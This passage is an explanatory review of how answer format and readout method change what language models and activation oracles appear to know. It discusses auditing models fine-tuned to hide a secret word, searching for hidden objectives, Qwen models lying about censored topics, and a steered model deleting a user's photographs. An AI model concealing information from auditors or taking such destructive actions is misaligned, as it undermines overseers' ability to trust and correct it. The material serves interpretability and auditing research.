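# How answer format shapes what language models, and the tools that read them, appear to know

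## Answer formats, scoring methods and the tools that use them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most common way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. Researchers ask about facts, the model's own states, or the quality of a text. In recent years they have also questioned a second model that takes the first model's internal computations as input. The answer format for any of these questions can be open-ended, multiple choice, or yes-or-no.

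Open questions can produce much better or much worse results than questions that supply the possible answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models (trained them further) using biographies of a hundred invented people. The models then answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but scored near chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found the reverse in a model that answers questions about another model's activations, the vectors of numbers a network computes while it processes text. The model succeeded in 2 of 16 cases with an open question and in 11 of 16 when the question named the two possible answers.

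### One secret word, asked four ways

Karvonen and colleagues tested twenty language models fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, each giving hints about its own secret word without ever saying it. One model's word was "moon". If a user asks for the word outright, the model refuses or gives another hint. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An auditor with access to the Taboo model's network can record its activations and pass them to an oracle, but still has to decide how to ask about the word.

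| Method | What the oracle gets | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What is the secret word?" | Near 0% for a guess from the whole dictionary, at most 5% for a guess among the twenty words |
| Four options | "Is the secret word moon, gold, cloud or leaf?" | 25% |
| Yes/no | "Is the secret word moon?" | 50%, if half the questions name a wrong word |
| Scoring twenty candidates | The open question again; the auditor compares the oracle's probability for each of the twenty words | 5% |

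The condition on the yes/no row matters because an oracle that always says yes gets full marks if the auditor asks only about the right word. For the open question, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives an upper limit on accuracy without activations. The oracle's input is then the same for all twenty models, so its answer cannot depend on which model the auditor is testing, and it can be right at most one time in twenty.

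Guessing rates alone can produce a large gap in scores between formats. An oracle that recovers the word in 20% of cases and guesses at random in the rest would score about 20% on the open question, 24% with twenty candidates, 40% with four options and 60% on yes/no questions, even though it extracts the same information from the activations each time.

Torrielli and colleagues ran the open question and the twenty-word scoring on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each. Written answers contained the secret word in 22% to 43% of samples. Scoring the candidates raised this to between 53% and 65%, and blind guessing could account for only about four points of the rise. Almost all the wrong written answers contained none of the twenty words. The oracles wrote "secret" or "password" instead. Such generic words take probability away from the right one, an effect called surface form competition.

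### Format and readout

Both of those tests put the same question in the same words. The difference lay in the readout, meaning how the researchers took the answer from the model. One readout is the text the model writes. Another is the probability it gives to particular answer words, which comes from its logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next token. Researchers can also skip the output altogether and measure the activations. To score a candidate word *w*, Torrielli and colleagues added up the log probabilities of its tokens to get a score *s(w)*, then divided by the total over the twenty candidates:

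P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v))

They call this "forced choice", though that name usually refers to a test whose questions list the options. Here, the oracle's input doesn't include the list.

Jo did the opposite, changing the format while keeping the readout fixed. The target model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it nearly always recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The oracle received activations from the point where the model was stating this answer, so the test should have been easy. The oracle wrote the correct answer 2 times out of 16 when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 times when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The last question invites a guess, but on activations from unrelated prompts the oracle answered "drive" 83% of the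 time, so 11 answers of "walk" are well above its usual rate.

Changing only the readout method can also reverse a conclusion about what a model knows. *Latent Introspection* (2026) asked models whether someone had inserted a concept into their activations. It reports cases where the signal was too weak to show in sampled answers but was visible in the intermediate layers.

Many comparisons change both the answer format and the scoring method. If a study compares a freely written answer with the probability of the letter B in a four-option test, it can't show which change made the difference. Even careful designs have this problem to some degree. When Torrielli and colleagues asked oracles how confident they were, they compared a written number from 0 to 100 with the probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The question stayed the same, but both the permitted answers and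 the readout changed.

### How the tools work

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained on activations to predict a single property. A probe for "moon" would compute a weighted sum *w·h + b* of the numbers in an activation vector *h* and answer "moon" when the sum is above zero. Each new property needs a new probe, trained on labelled examples. A probe can also be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to predict. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained probes that identified the hidden word of Taboo models almost perfectly. But activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have recognised the copy rather than the word.

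The logit lens, which needs no training, applies a model's own output layer to an intermediate layer to show which words score highest there. In one Taboo model, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports a clear peak for the secret word "smile" around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reason that the method can work because a model has to represent a secret to use it, even if it suppresses the secret in its final output.

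An activation oracle takes more machinery. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens and then the question, for instance "Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the secret word?" Each placeholder stands for one recorded activation vector **v**. At an early layer of the oracle, the code adds **v** to the oracle's own vector **h** at that position:

**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

Dividing by ‖**v**‖ removes the recorded vector's length, so the oracle receives only its direction, rescaled to a size the oracle can handle. The oracle is a copy of the target's original model with a small set of extra trained weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples: questions about a model's standing instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded position.

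More than half of the examples in this training reward the oracle for reconstructing nearby text, and Jakkli and colleagues warn in *current activation oracles are hard to use* that a correct answer may be text inversion, meaning that the oracle has rebuilt the surrounding words and revealed nothing about the model's state. Text inversion can't produce the answer in the Taboo game, because the secret word is not in the text. The AI company Anthropic, in its own account of the method, warns that the target may have registered several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and the oracle may draw that conclusion itself. Training can also make oracles worse at finding what a model hides. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of a model that hid a particular word, the oracles became worse at naming that word. For models trained to give helpful hints,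 the ordinary oracle recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for the specially trained one.

Concept injection puts a concept into a model's activations and then asks the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Claude models on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for the concept. Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector at one layer, which worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. The model was asked whether it detected an injected thought (a yes/no question) and what the thought was about (an open question). Control trials measure how often the model says yes when nothing has been injected.

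When there are thousands of open-ended answers, the grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model used to grade or compare texts. Lindsey's judge checked whether an answer was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before mentioning the concept. The grading rule affects the result. The 35% that Bersia and Gaintseva found rises to 51% if a judge also accepts close associates of the secret word. A judge can still be more accurate than a pattern-matching script. Jo first scored the car-wash answers with such a script, which disagreed with human labels on 20 of 32 new test cases, and replaced it with a judge that agreed with them on 62 of 64.

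### Sensitivity, criterion and calibration

For yes/no questions, the hit rate *H* is the share of true cases that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of false cases that get a yes. A single accuracy figure mixes the two. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, splits them differently:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the answers separate true cases from false ones, and is zero when they don't. The criterion *c* is the amount of evidence at which the model switches from no to yes, measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of case. A positive *c* means the model is biased toward answering no. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms without improving the model's ability to tell the cases apart.

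Two models can therefore get the same score while behaving in opposite ways. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two such models, tested on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely calls the tool and the other calls it on most examples. The criterion also reflects a preference for the word "no" itself, which Dong and colleagues isolated by rewording questions so that "no" meant "act".

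A bias towards one answer cannot push d′ below zero, because it shifts the answers to true and false cases alike. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers often ranked them in the wrong order. A bias towards "human" cannot cause that reversal, so the evidence behind the answers must itself have been reversed.

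When a model gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, AUROC takes the place of d′. AUROC is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Its advantage is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out in true and false cases, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions of a study of three models.

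Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence can identify its right answers. A model that is right 22% of the time and reports 22% confidence on every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. One of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested, built on Gemma-2-9B, showed a milder version of this problem. The probability of its written answer had a calibration error of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.67. Scoring the twenty candidates instead worsened the calibration error to 0.090 but improved the AUROC to 0.92.

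### Three senses of "the model knows"

The claim that a Taboo model knows the word "moon" can mean that the word can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model uses it to produce its hints, or that the model can report it when asked.

Being able to decode information from inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a basic principle of interpretability research in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers usually test for use by removing or altering the information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) gives a clear example, though from one model and only 28 base conversations. A conversation partner's level of expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output, and interventions began to affect the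 output only near layer 36. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about single features. Altering features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

A model can also use information without reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a "pain" vector to the activations of open-weight models. A probe distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy. The vector also changed what the models did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under pain and in 16% to 29% under sadness. Yet when it had to pick from five options what had changed, it chose pain in none of 2,880 trials. After a small amount of extra training, the smaller models gave correct reports on every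 held-out task, so the information was available to report, at least in those models.

Report is the sense of knowing that depends most on answer format. In *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B wrote "isolationism" in all 21 attempts when given a definition of "unilateralism", but it picked the right word from four options in every order tested. The paper borrows a distinction from memory research and calls such a word available but not accessible. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses slightly different categories: what a model says about its state, what it does next, and whether it can predict its own changes of mind better than an outsider who sees only the text.

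Researchers disagree about which answer format to trust. Some favour giving the model a list of candidate answers, because generic wording in an open-ended answer can hide what the model knows. Others favour open-ended answers, because a list gives away information the model may not have had. A third view, from signal detection theory, is that a yes/no answer largely measures the model's threshold for saying yes. Still other researchers use probabilities and activations instead of written answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) takes this approach and defines a model as having hidden knowledge when some function of its internal states ranks answers more accurately than any function of its output probabilities.

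## The case for offering candidate answers

To answer an open question correctly, an activation oracle must find the information in the activations and express it in words the auditor will accept. Those who favour candidate lists argue that the auditor cares only about the first step, and that the second often goes wrong. For example, an oracle may write "password" even though it has picked up strong evidence for "moon". If the auditor compares the probabilities of the candidate words, the oracle no longer has to infer what kind of answer the auditor wants.

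On this view, a score on an open question is only a lower bound on what the oracle extracted. The view also predicts that when the written answer is wrong, the candidate scores should still favour the right word far more often than chance.

### What candidate scoring recovered

The secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues tests this prediction. For each readout, it uses 6,000 samples that combine the 20 words, 100 prompts to the target (such as "Hint me"), and three wordings of the question to the oracle. Every sample has one exact answer, so scoring didn't require an LLM judge.

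| Oracle | Correct in written text | Correct by candidate scoring | Wrong written answers where scoring found the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 32% |

The last column covers written answers that named none of the twenty words, which made up 98% to 100% of all errors. A random guess among the twenty would have been right in about 5% of these cases.

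A single written answer could miss the secret word by chance, so the team also sampled twenty answers to each question. In 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty contained the word. Candidate scoring still found it in 23% to 30% of those cases. This is the best evidence for the view, because an auditor who relied on written text would have missed the word in these cases even after sampling twenty answers.

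Scoring can also miss words that the written answer got right. On Gemma-3-27B, the corrected errors should have raised accuracy by about 18 points, but it rose by only 12, so in about 6% of samples scoring must have missed a word that the written answer had named. The other three oracles show almost no such loss.

### Why "secret" beats "moon"

Suppose an oracle gives these probabilities to the possible answers:

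| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "secret" | .30 |
| "password" | .15 |
| "moon" | .12 |
| The other 19 candidates together | .08 |
| All other words together | .35 |

If the oracle always writes its most probable word, it writes "secret". An auditor who scores only the listed candidates finds that "moon" has .12 of their combined probability of .20, so it ranks first with .12 / .20 = .60. The oracle's computation is the same in both cases, and "moon" is the most probable candidate even when the oracle writes "secret".

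The real errors look like this example. The oracles often copied a word from the question, and 14% of the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's answers were empty.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term in its title, is mainly about synonyms. One example is the question of what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model also gives probability to "bathtub", which is equally correct and isn't on the list. The paper also mentions generic replies such as "I don't know" as a problem. The oracles' errors belong with these generic replies, since "secret" is not another name for the moon.

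A candidate list excludes generic words, but it doesn't solve the problem of synonyms. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" in the list. The same could happen to an oracle. In the example above, suppose that "ship" has .05 of the probability and "boat", which is not on the list, has .10. The oracle then gives more probability to a vessel than to the moon, but candidate scoring still returns "moon".

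Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when an auditor can rule this out. Competition from synonyms cannot change the winner if

1 − Σ P(option) < P(first) − P(second)

That is, the probability outside the list must be smaller than the leading option's margin over the runner-up. In the example, .80 lies outside the list and the margin is .07, so the condition fails badly. Some of the remaining errors could therefore be wording errors too, but this doesn't undermine the accuracy gains, which Torrielli and colleagues measured against known secrets.

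Another way to reduce the competition is to print the options in the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on six language models and three multiple-choice datasets. With lettered options and one worked example, almost all the probability moved onto the listed answers, but this did not always make the models more accurate. The instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 did well only when the options were shown, while GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text, did best without them. Oracles are built on instruction-tuned chat models, so printed options may well help them, but Torrielli and colleagues scored the candidates without showing the list.

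### How far to trust each answer

An auditor also needs to know which answers to believe. Torrielli and colleagues compared five readouts of confidence:

- the probability of the answer word the oracle wrote
- the share of twenty sampled answers that agree on the most common word
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked for its confidence
- the probability of the label "very high" among five confidence labels
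- the probability of the winning word in candidate scoring

Each cell below gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better, and then the AUROC, where higher is better.

| Readout | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of written answer | .255 / .840 | .131 / .835 | .037 / .666 | .151 / .905 |
| Agreement of twenty answers | .057 / .829 | .147 / .851 | .177 / .724 | .134 / .887 |
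| Written number | .582 / .516 | .753 / .404 | .783 / .500 | .562 / .531 |
| Probability of "very high" | .425 / .812 | .069 / .778 | .181 / .635 | .088 / .813 |
| Candidate scoring | .078 / .940 | .080 / .936 | .090 / .922 | .131 / .959 |

Candidate scoring has the best AUROC on every oracle. If an auditor keeps only the more confident half of candidate scoring's answers, at least nine in ten of those are right. The comparison is imperfect because candidate scoring is judged on its own answers and the other readouts are judged on written ones, but the gap is large.

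Offering candidate answers gives good calibration, though not the best on any of the four oracles. This matters less if the auditor has some labelled examples to rescale with. After rescaling on a random half of the data, almost every readout had a calibration error close to zero on the other half, even the written number. Calibration carried over less well when the team fitted the rescaling on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, which is closer to an auditor's situation with a new secret. Rescaling can't change how the answers rank, so the advantage in AUROC remains.

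The written confidence number was useless, because the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to write higher numbers when it was wrong. The five labels did better. "Very high" was the most probable label nearly every time, but its probability varied in a way that helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. As with the secret words, the probabilities of a few fixed options carried information that the written answer lost. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that chat models tend to state high confidence and that the oracles inherit this tendency.

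### Vague answers and a fifteen-question test

A secret word is an unusually well-defined target. An auditor is more likely to ask why a model changed its answer partway through a calculation, and an oracle's reply to that question can be too vague to test. Jakkli and colleagues, in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked an oracle 77 questions about Qwen3-32B's reasoning on maths, physics and logic problems. An LLM judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A typical one was that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. Other answers were specific but wrong. When the target model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle described eggs laid by hens.

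A list of options makes the oracle choose a specific answer. Jakkli and colleagues had a language model write four possible descriptions of what was happening at points where the target was about to reconsider. In one case, the target had two conflicting results, 168 and 840, and the oracle correctly chose the option that the target was uncertain between them. The other options included that it was confident in one result while checking the other. Over 15 such questions, the oracle scored 66%, against 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point, usually ". Wait" or "? Wait".

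Those percentages correspond to about 10 and 7 right answers out of 15. The oracle almost certainly did better than random guessing, which would get 10 or more right in fewer than one test in a thousand with four options per question. It is much less clear that the oracle did better than the text-only model. The 95% confidence intervals run from 38% to 88% for the oracle and from 21% to 73% for the text-only model. Even in the case most favourable to the oracle, where it got the same seven questions right plus three more, luck alone would put all three differences in its favour one time in eight. If the true scores were 66% and 47%, a test would need roughly a hundred questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

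The comparison itself is another problem, and more questions would not fix it. The text-only model saw one or two tokens, while the activations at those tokens can carry information about everything that came before, so the oracle could have beaten it by recovering more of the earlier text. Torrielli and colleagues present their 6,000 samples per oracle as confirmation that constrained formats give more signal. That conclusion is fair for secret words, but the samples don't show that an oracle can recognise why a model is reconsidering.

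Vagueness may also come partly from training, in which case offering lists is not the only way to reduce it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the conversational part of the usual training data, which they thought encouraged vague answers. To make the new data, a language model splits a target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with other changes to the training, this raised the oracle's score for specific answers from .076 to .205, on a scale where zero is chance. The new oracle was clearly less vague, but its answers still needed much improvement.

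### Text inversion and the no-activation baseline

A list of candidate answers makes responses easier to score, but a right answer can still come from text inversion or the oracle's own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the workshop version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, calls for runs without activations and tests that control for text inversion to become standard.

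One control is to give a language model the text without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using benchmarks from earlier work on tools that turn activations into words. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, a trained activation reader and the text-only model both averaged 64%. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68% and the activation reader 61%.

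Li and colleagues then did text inversion deliberately, training one model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations and giving the reconstruction to an ordinary model along with the question. This method got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the activation reader, and 76% of the sports, compared with 84%. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a tool has read anything beyond the input text.

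A stricter control keeps the words the same but varies the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. At the point of measurement, they forced the model to process the same words for the incomplete problem as for the complete one. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, and gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. It named the missing fact at most once.

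They also edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it would reconsider for a different reason, but left the words at the measurement point unchanged. The oracle correctly changed its answer in 8 of 15 such cases, and all eight new answers repeated a word that appeared just before the measurement point.

Running the oracle without activations tests for the second problem, that it may answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues tried this on topics censored in China, which Qwen models often refuse to discuss or lie about. Across three topics, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and 7 of 9 without them. The oracle was built from Qwen and had already learned the facts, and its extra training seems to have weakened the tendency to hide them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but there is no sign that it needed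 them.

The secret-word results pass both checks, since neither the surrounding text nor the oracle's own knowledge reveals the word. The fifteen-question test rules out neither source. A multiple-choice test needs a no-activation run even more than an open question does, because the right answer is among the options the oracle sees. The auditor can give the oracle the same options without activations and see which one it favors. Only a change from that baseline when the activations are added counts as evidence about the target.

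Bauer and colleagues have since included a test in their oracle benchmark that checks whether an oracle's answers change when identical words come from different contexts. Their improved oracle did significantly better on this test than the original. The failure that Jakkli and colleagues found may therefore be limited to the first generation of oracles.

### Auditing without a list

The obvious objection to candidate scoring is that an auditor has no candidates when the secret is unknown. Torrielli and colleagues accept this and call it the hardest case and the most important one for auditing, because someone searching for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance what it is.

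One reply is that the auditor can collect candidates first and then score them. The oracle's own answers are a natural source, but a list made from twenty answers to one question would have missed the secret word in 44% to 64% of cases. Pooling answers over many prompts should miss fewer, since on three of the four oracles every secret word was the most common answer at least some of the time. On Gemma-2-9B, "wave" and "song" were never the most common answer, so even a pooled list might leave them out.

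The other reply is to drop the list of candidates and keep only the cases where the oracle answers consistently. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% on all cases to 94.3% on those kept. But the filter kept only 19.4% of the cases and discarded about three in five of the correct answers. An auditor who wants a few reliable leads may accept that loss, while one who needs to rule out hidden knowledge can't.

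A list that omits the correct answer is worse than no list, because candidate scoring always produces a winner. In the earlier example, suppose the auditor leaves out "moon". The other nineteen words together have .08 of the probability. If "cloud" has .05 of that, it wins with a score of .05 / .08, or about .63. The auditor gets a wrong answer, with slightly more confidence than "moon" had when it was on the list. The high AUROC that Torrielli and colleagues found doesn't show that the method is reliable in this case, since their list always contained the secret word.

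An auditor could check the total probability of the list before dividing by it, since a low total may mean the list is incomplete. In the example, the total falls from .20 to .08 when "moon" is missing. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the same total to measure surface form competition. The auditor would first have to learn what totals are normal by testing secrets that are already known. Adding words that are certainly wrong would also help, because a real secret should be clearly more probable than they are.

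Candidates also start with different chances. A language model may find "moon" a likelier answer than "clock" before it has seen any evidence. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

score(w) = P(w | question) / P(w | neutral prompt)

For an oracle, the denominator could be the answer's probability in the no-activation run. If "moon" has a probability of .12 with activations and .10 without, its score is 1.2. If "clock" has .04 with activations and .004 without, its score is 10, so "clock" becomes the better guess.

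The correction can greatly improve accuracy or reduce it. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science set. Holtzman and colleagues think many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so a preference for familiar wording helps there. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction helped whenever the prompt did not show the options, and generally hurt the strongest models when it did. Torrielli and colleagues scored candidates without showing the options in the prompt, so the correction looks worth trying on oracles.

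The secret words differed widely in difficulty. When the Qwen3-8B oracle answered in text, its most common answer was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". For the Gemma-3-27B oracle, "rock" was among the easiest words, at 59%, and "song" was the hardest, at 5%. Word frequency in English can't explain a pattern that changes so much between oracles. A single success is weak evidence, since an oracle that always said "moon" would always be right about the model hiding "moon". Torrielli and colleagues' overall figures avoid this problem because all twenty words appear equally often.

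An oracle's probabilities can mislead in the same way as its text. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on a model hiding one word also gave that word a lower probability and a worse rank. When they tested such oracles on a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon", those trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and those trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. An auditor whose candidate list contained exactly those two words would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the oracle. A probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations well above chance, so even the candidate scores understated how much information the oracle had about the word.

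## The case for open-ended answers

A list of candidate answers tells a model what kind of answer the questioner wants, but also gives away part of the answer. When Jo's question to an activation oracle named walking and driving, a slight lean towards one word was enough to decide the answer. Those who favour open questions argue that such a lean isn't knowledge, and that a model shows knowledge only when it answers without such help.

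Open questions are hard to get right by accident, so a right answer is better evidence that the model knows the fact. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knows some fact, and that a model without the fact guesses evenly among *m* possible answers. A right answer then raises the tester's confidence to *m* / (*m* + 1). That is 67% for a yes/no question, 80% for four options, and 99.9% for an open question with a thousand plausible answers. The last figure is too high if the model has a default answer that it gives to every question, but the difference between the formats is still large.

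Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that people use language models to write answers, which is a different and harder task than telling a right answer from a few wrong ones.

### Guessing, elimination and cues

A model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest, will score

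observed = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (m · observed − 1) / (m − 1)

A score of 70% on four-option questions gives *k* = (2.8 − 1)/3 = 0.60. The model guessed on the other 40% and got a quarter of those right. The same 70% on yes/no questions gives only 0.40.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or knows nothing about it. If a model can rule out two of the four options on every question but has to guess between the other two, it will score about 50%. Its corrected score will be about a third, though it knows none of the answers.

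The options can also contain cues to the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that never sees the question might pick the can because it is the only drink. It might also infer from the other three, which don't degrade, that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can score by combining guessing with cues. The benchmark asks four-option questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours. GPT-5.4 scored 40.9% when it was given the questions and options but no audio. The formula gives *k* = 0.21 for this score, which would mean that the model knew about a fifth of the answers. Huang, Chu and colleagues had already filtered out questions that a language model could answer without the audio.

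A stricter correction replaces the 25% for blind guessing with that 40.9%. The best audio model scored 74.6%, which corrects to 0.66 with the ordinary formula and 0.57 with the stricter one. The stricter figure assumes that the audio model exploits cues as well as GPT-5.4 does, which nobody has checked.

### Answering without seeing the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models of the time the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of the options may have revealed the right answer.

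Memorised test questions don't seem to explain this. In one check, all four options were the right answer, so only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well. The models did no better than the baseline. A bias towards certain options explains only part of it. Balepur and colleagues showed each option alone and asked whether it was correct. If the model accepted *n* options and the right one was among them, it scored 1/*n*, the chance of picking the right one from those *n* at random. On two of the three benchmarks, the models did worse with single options than with all four together, which suggests that they were comparing the options with each other.

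Some of that comparing amounts to reasoning. When the models had to make up the missing question and then answer it, they did about as well as they did from the options alone. In 42% of the 43 cases where Llama 2 chose the right option and made up an answerable question, that question meant the same as the real one. A model that can reconstruct the question knows something about the subject, even if the options helped it a lot.

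The problem persists with newer models. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions left out of its training. The last column of the table applies the guessing formula to their results.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only | Share the formula would credit as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
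| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder MMLU, with ten options instead of four. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, and they seem to have made the right one easier to spot.

These figures show that the cues exist, but not that models rely on them in a normal test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning in 36 pairings of model and benchmark. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 pairings when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit the options, it should have raised options-only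 accuracy in more pairings.

### Matching free answers to a reference

Test makers have long preferred multiple choice because open answers are hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues argue that this is no longer a good reason. In their method, answer matching, the tested model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then compares this with the known correct answer. The second model doesn't need expertise in the subject because it only has to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

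One test of answer matching, in which a model compares a free-form answer with a reference answer, used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. The test measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a matcher of 1.7 billion parameters. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85% of its errors, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer without the options. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored 0.72 when it graded the answers without a reference.

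Two other results bear on how to question an oracle. One variant asked about each option separately and counted a problem as solved only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. It put the share of solved problems at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43, so it was often wrong about which problems the model could solve. A second variant was candidate scoring, the readout that Torrielli and colleagues used for secret words. Its π was 0.07, hardly better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model needs several steps of working to solve a competition problem and this readout allows none. Still, the result suggests that the success with secret words won't carry over to answers that a model has to work out.

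For questions in ordinary language, human graders marked 800 answers from MMLU-Pro and 800 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers also changed the ranking of models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points.

To get these results, though, Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, because many had several right answers or made no sense without their options. "Which of these is an example of erosion?" is clear only with the list. Options can therefore help a model legitimately, by clarifying the question. Answer matching also needs a reference answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have.

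### The same questions in both formats

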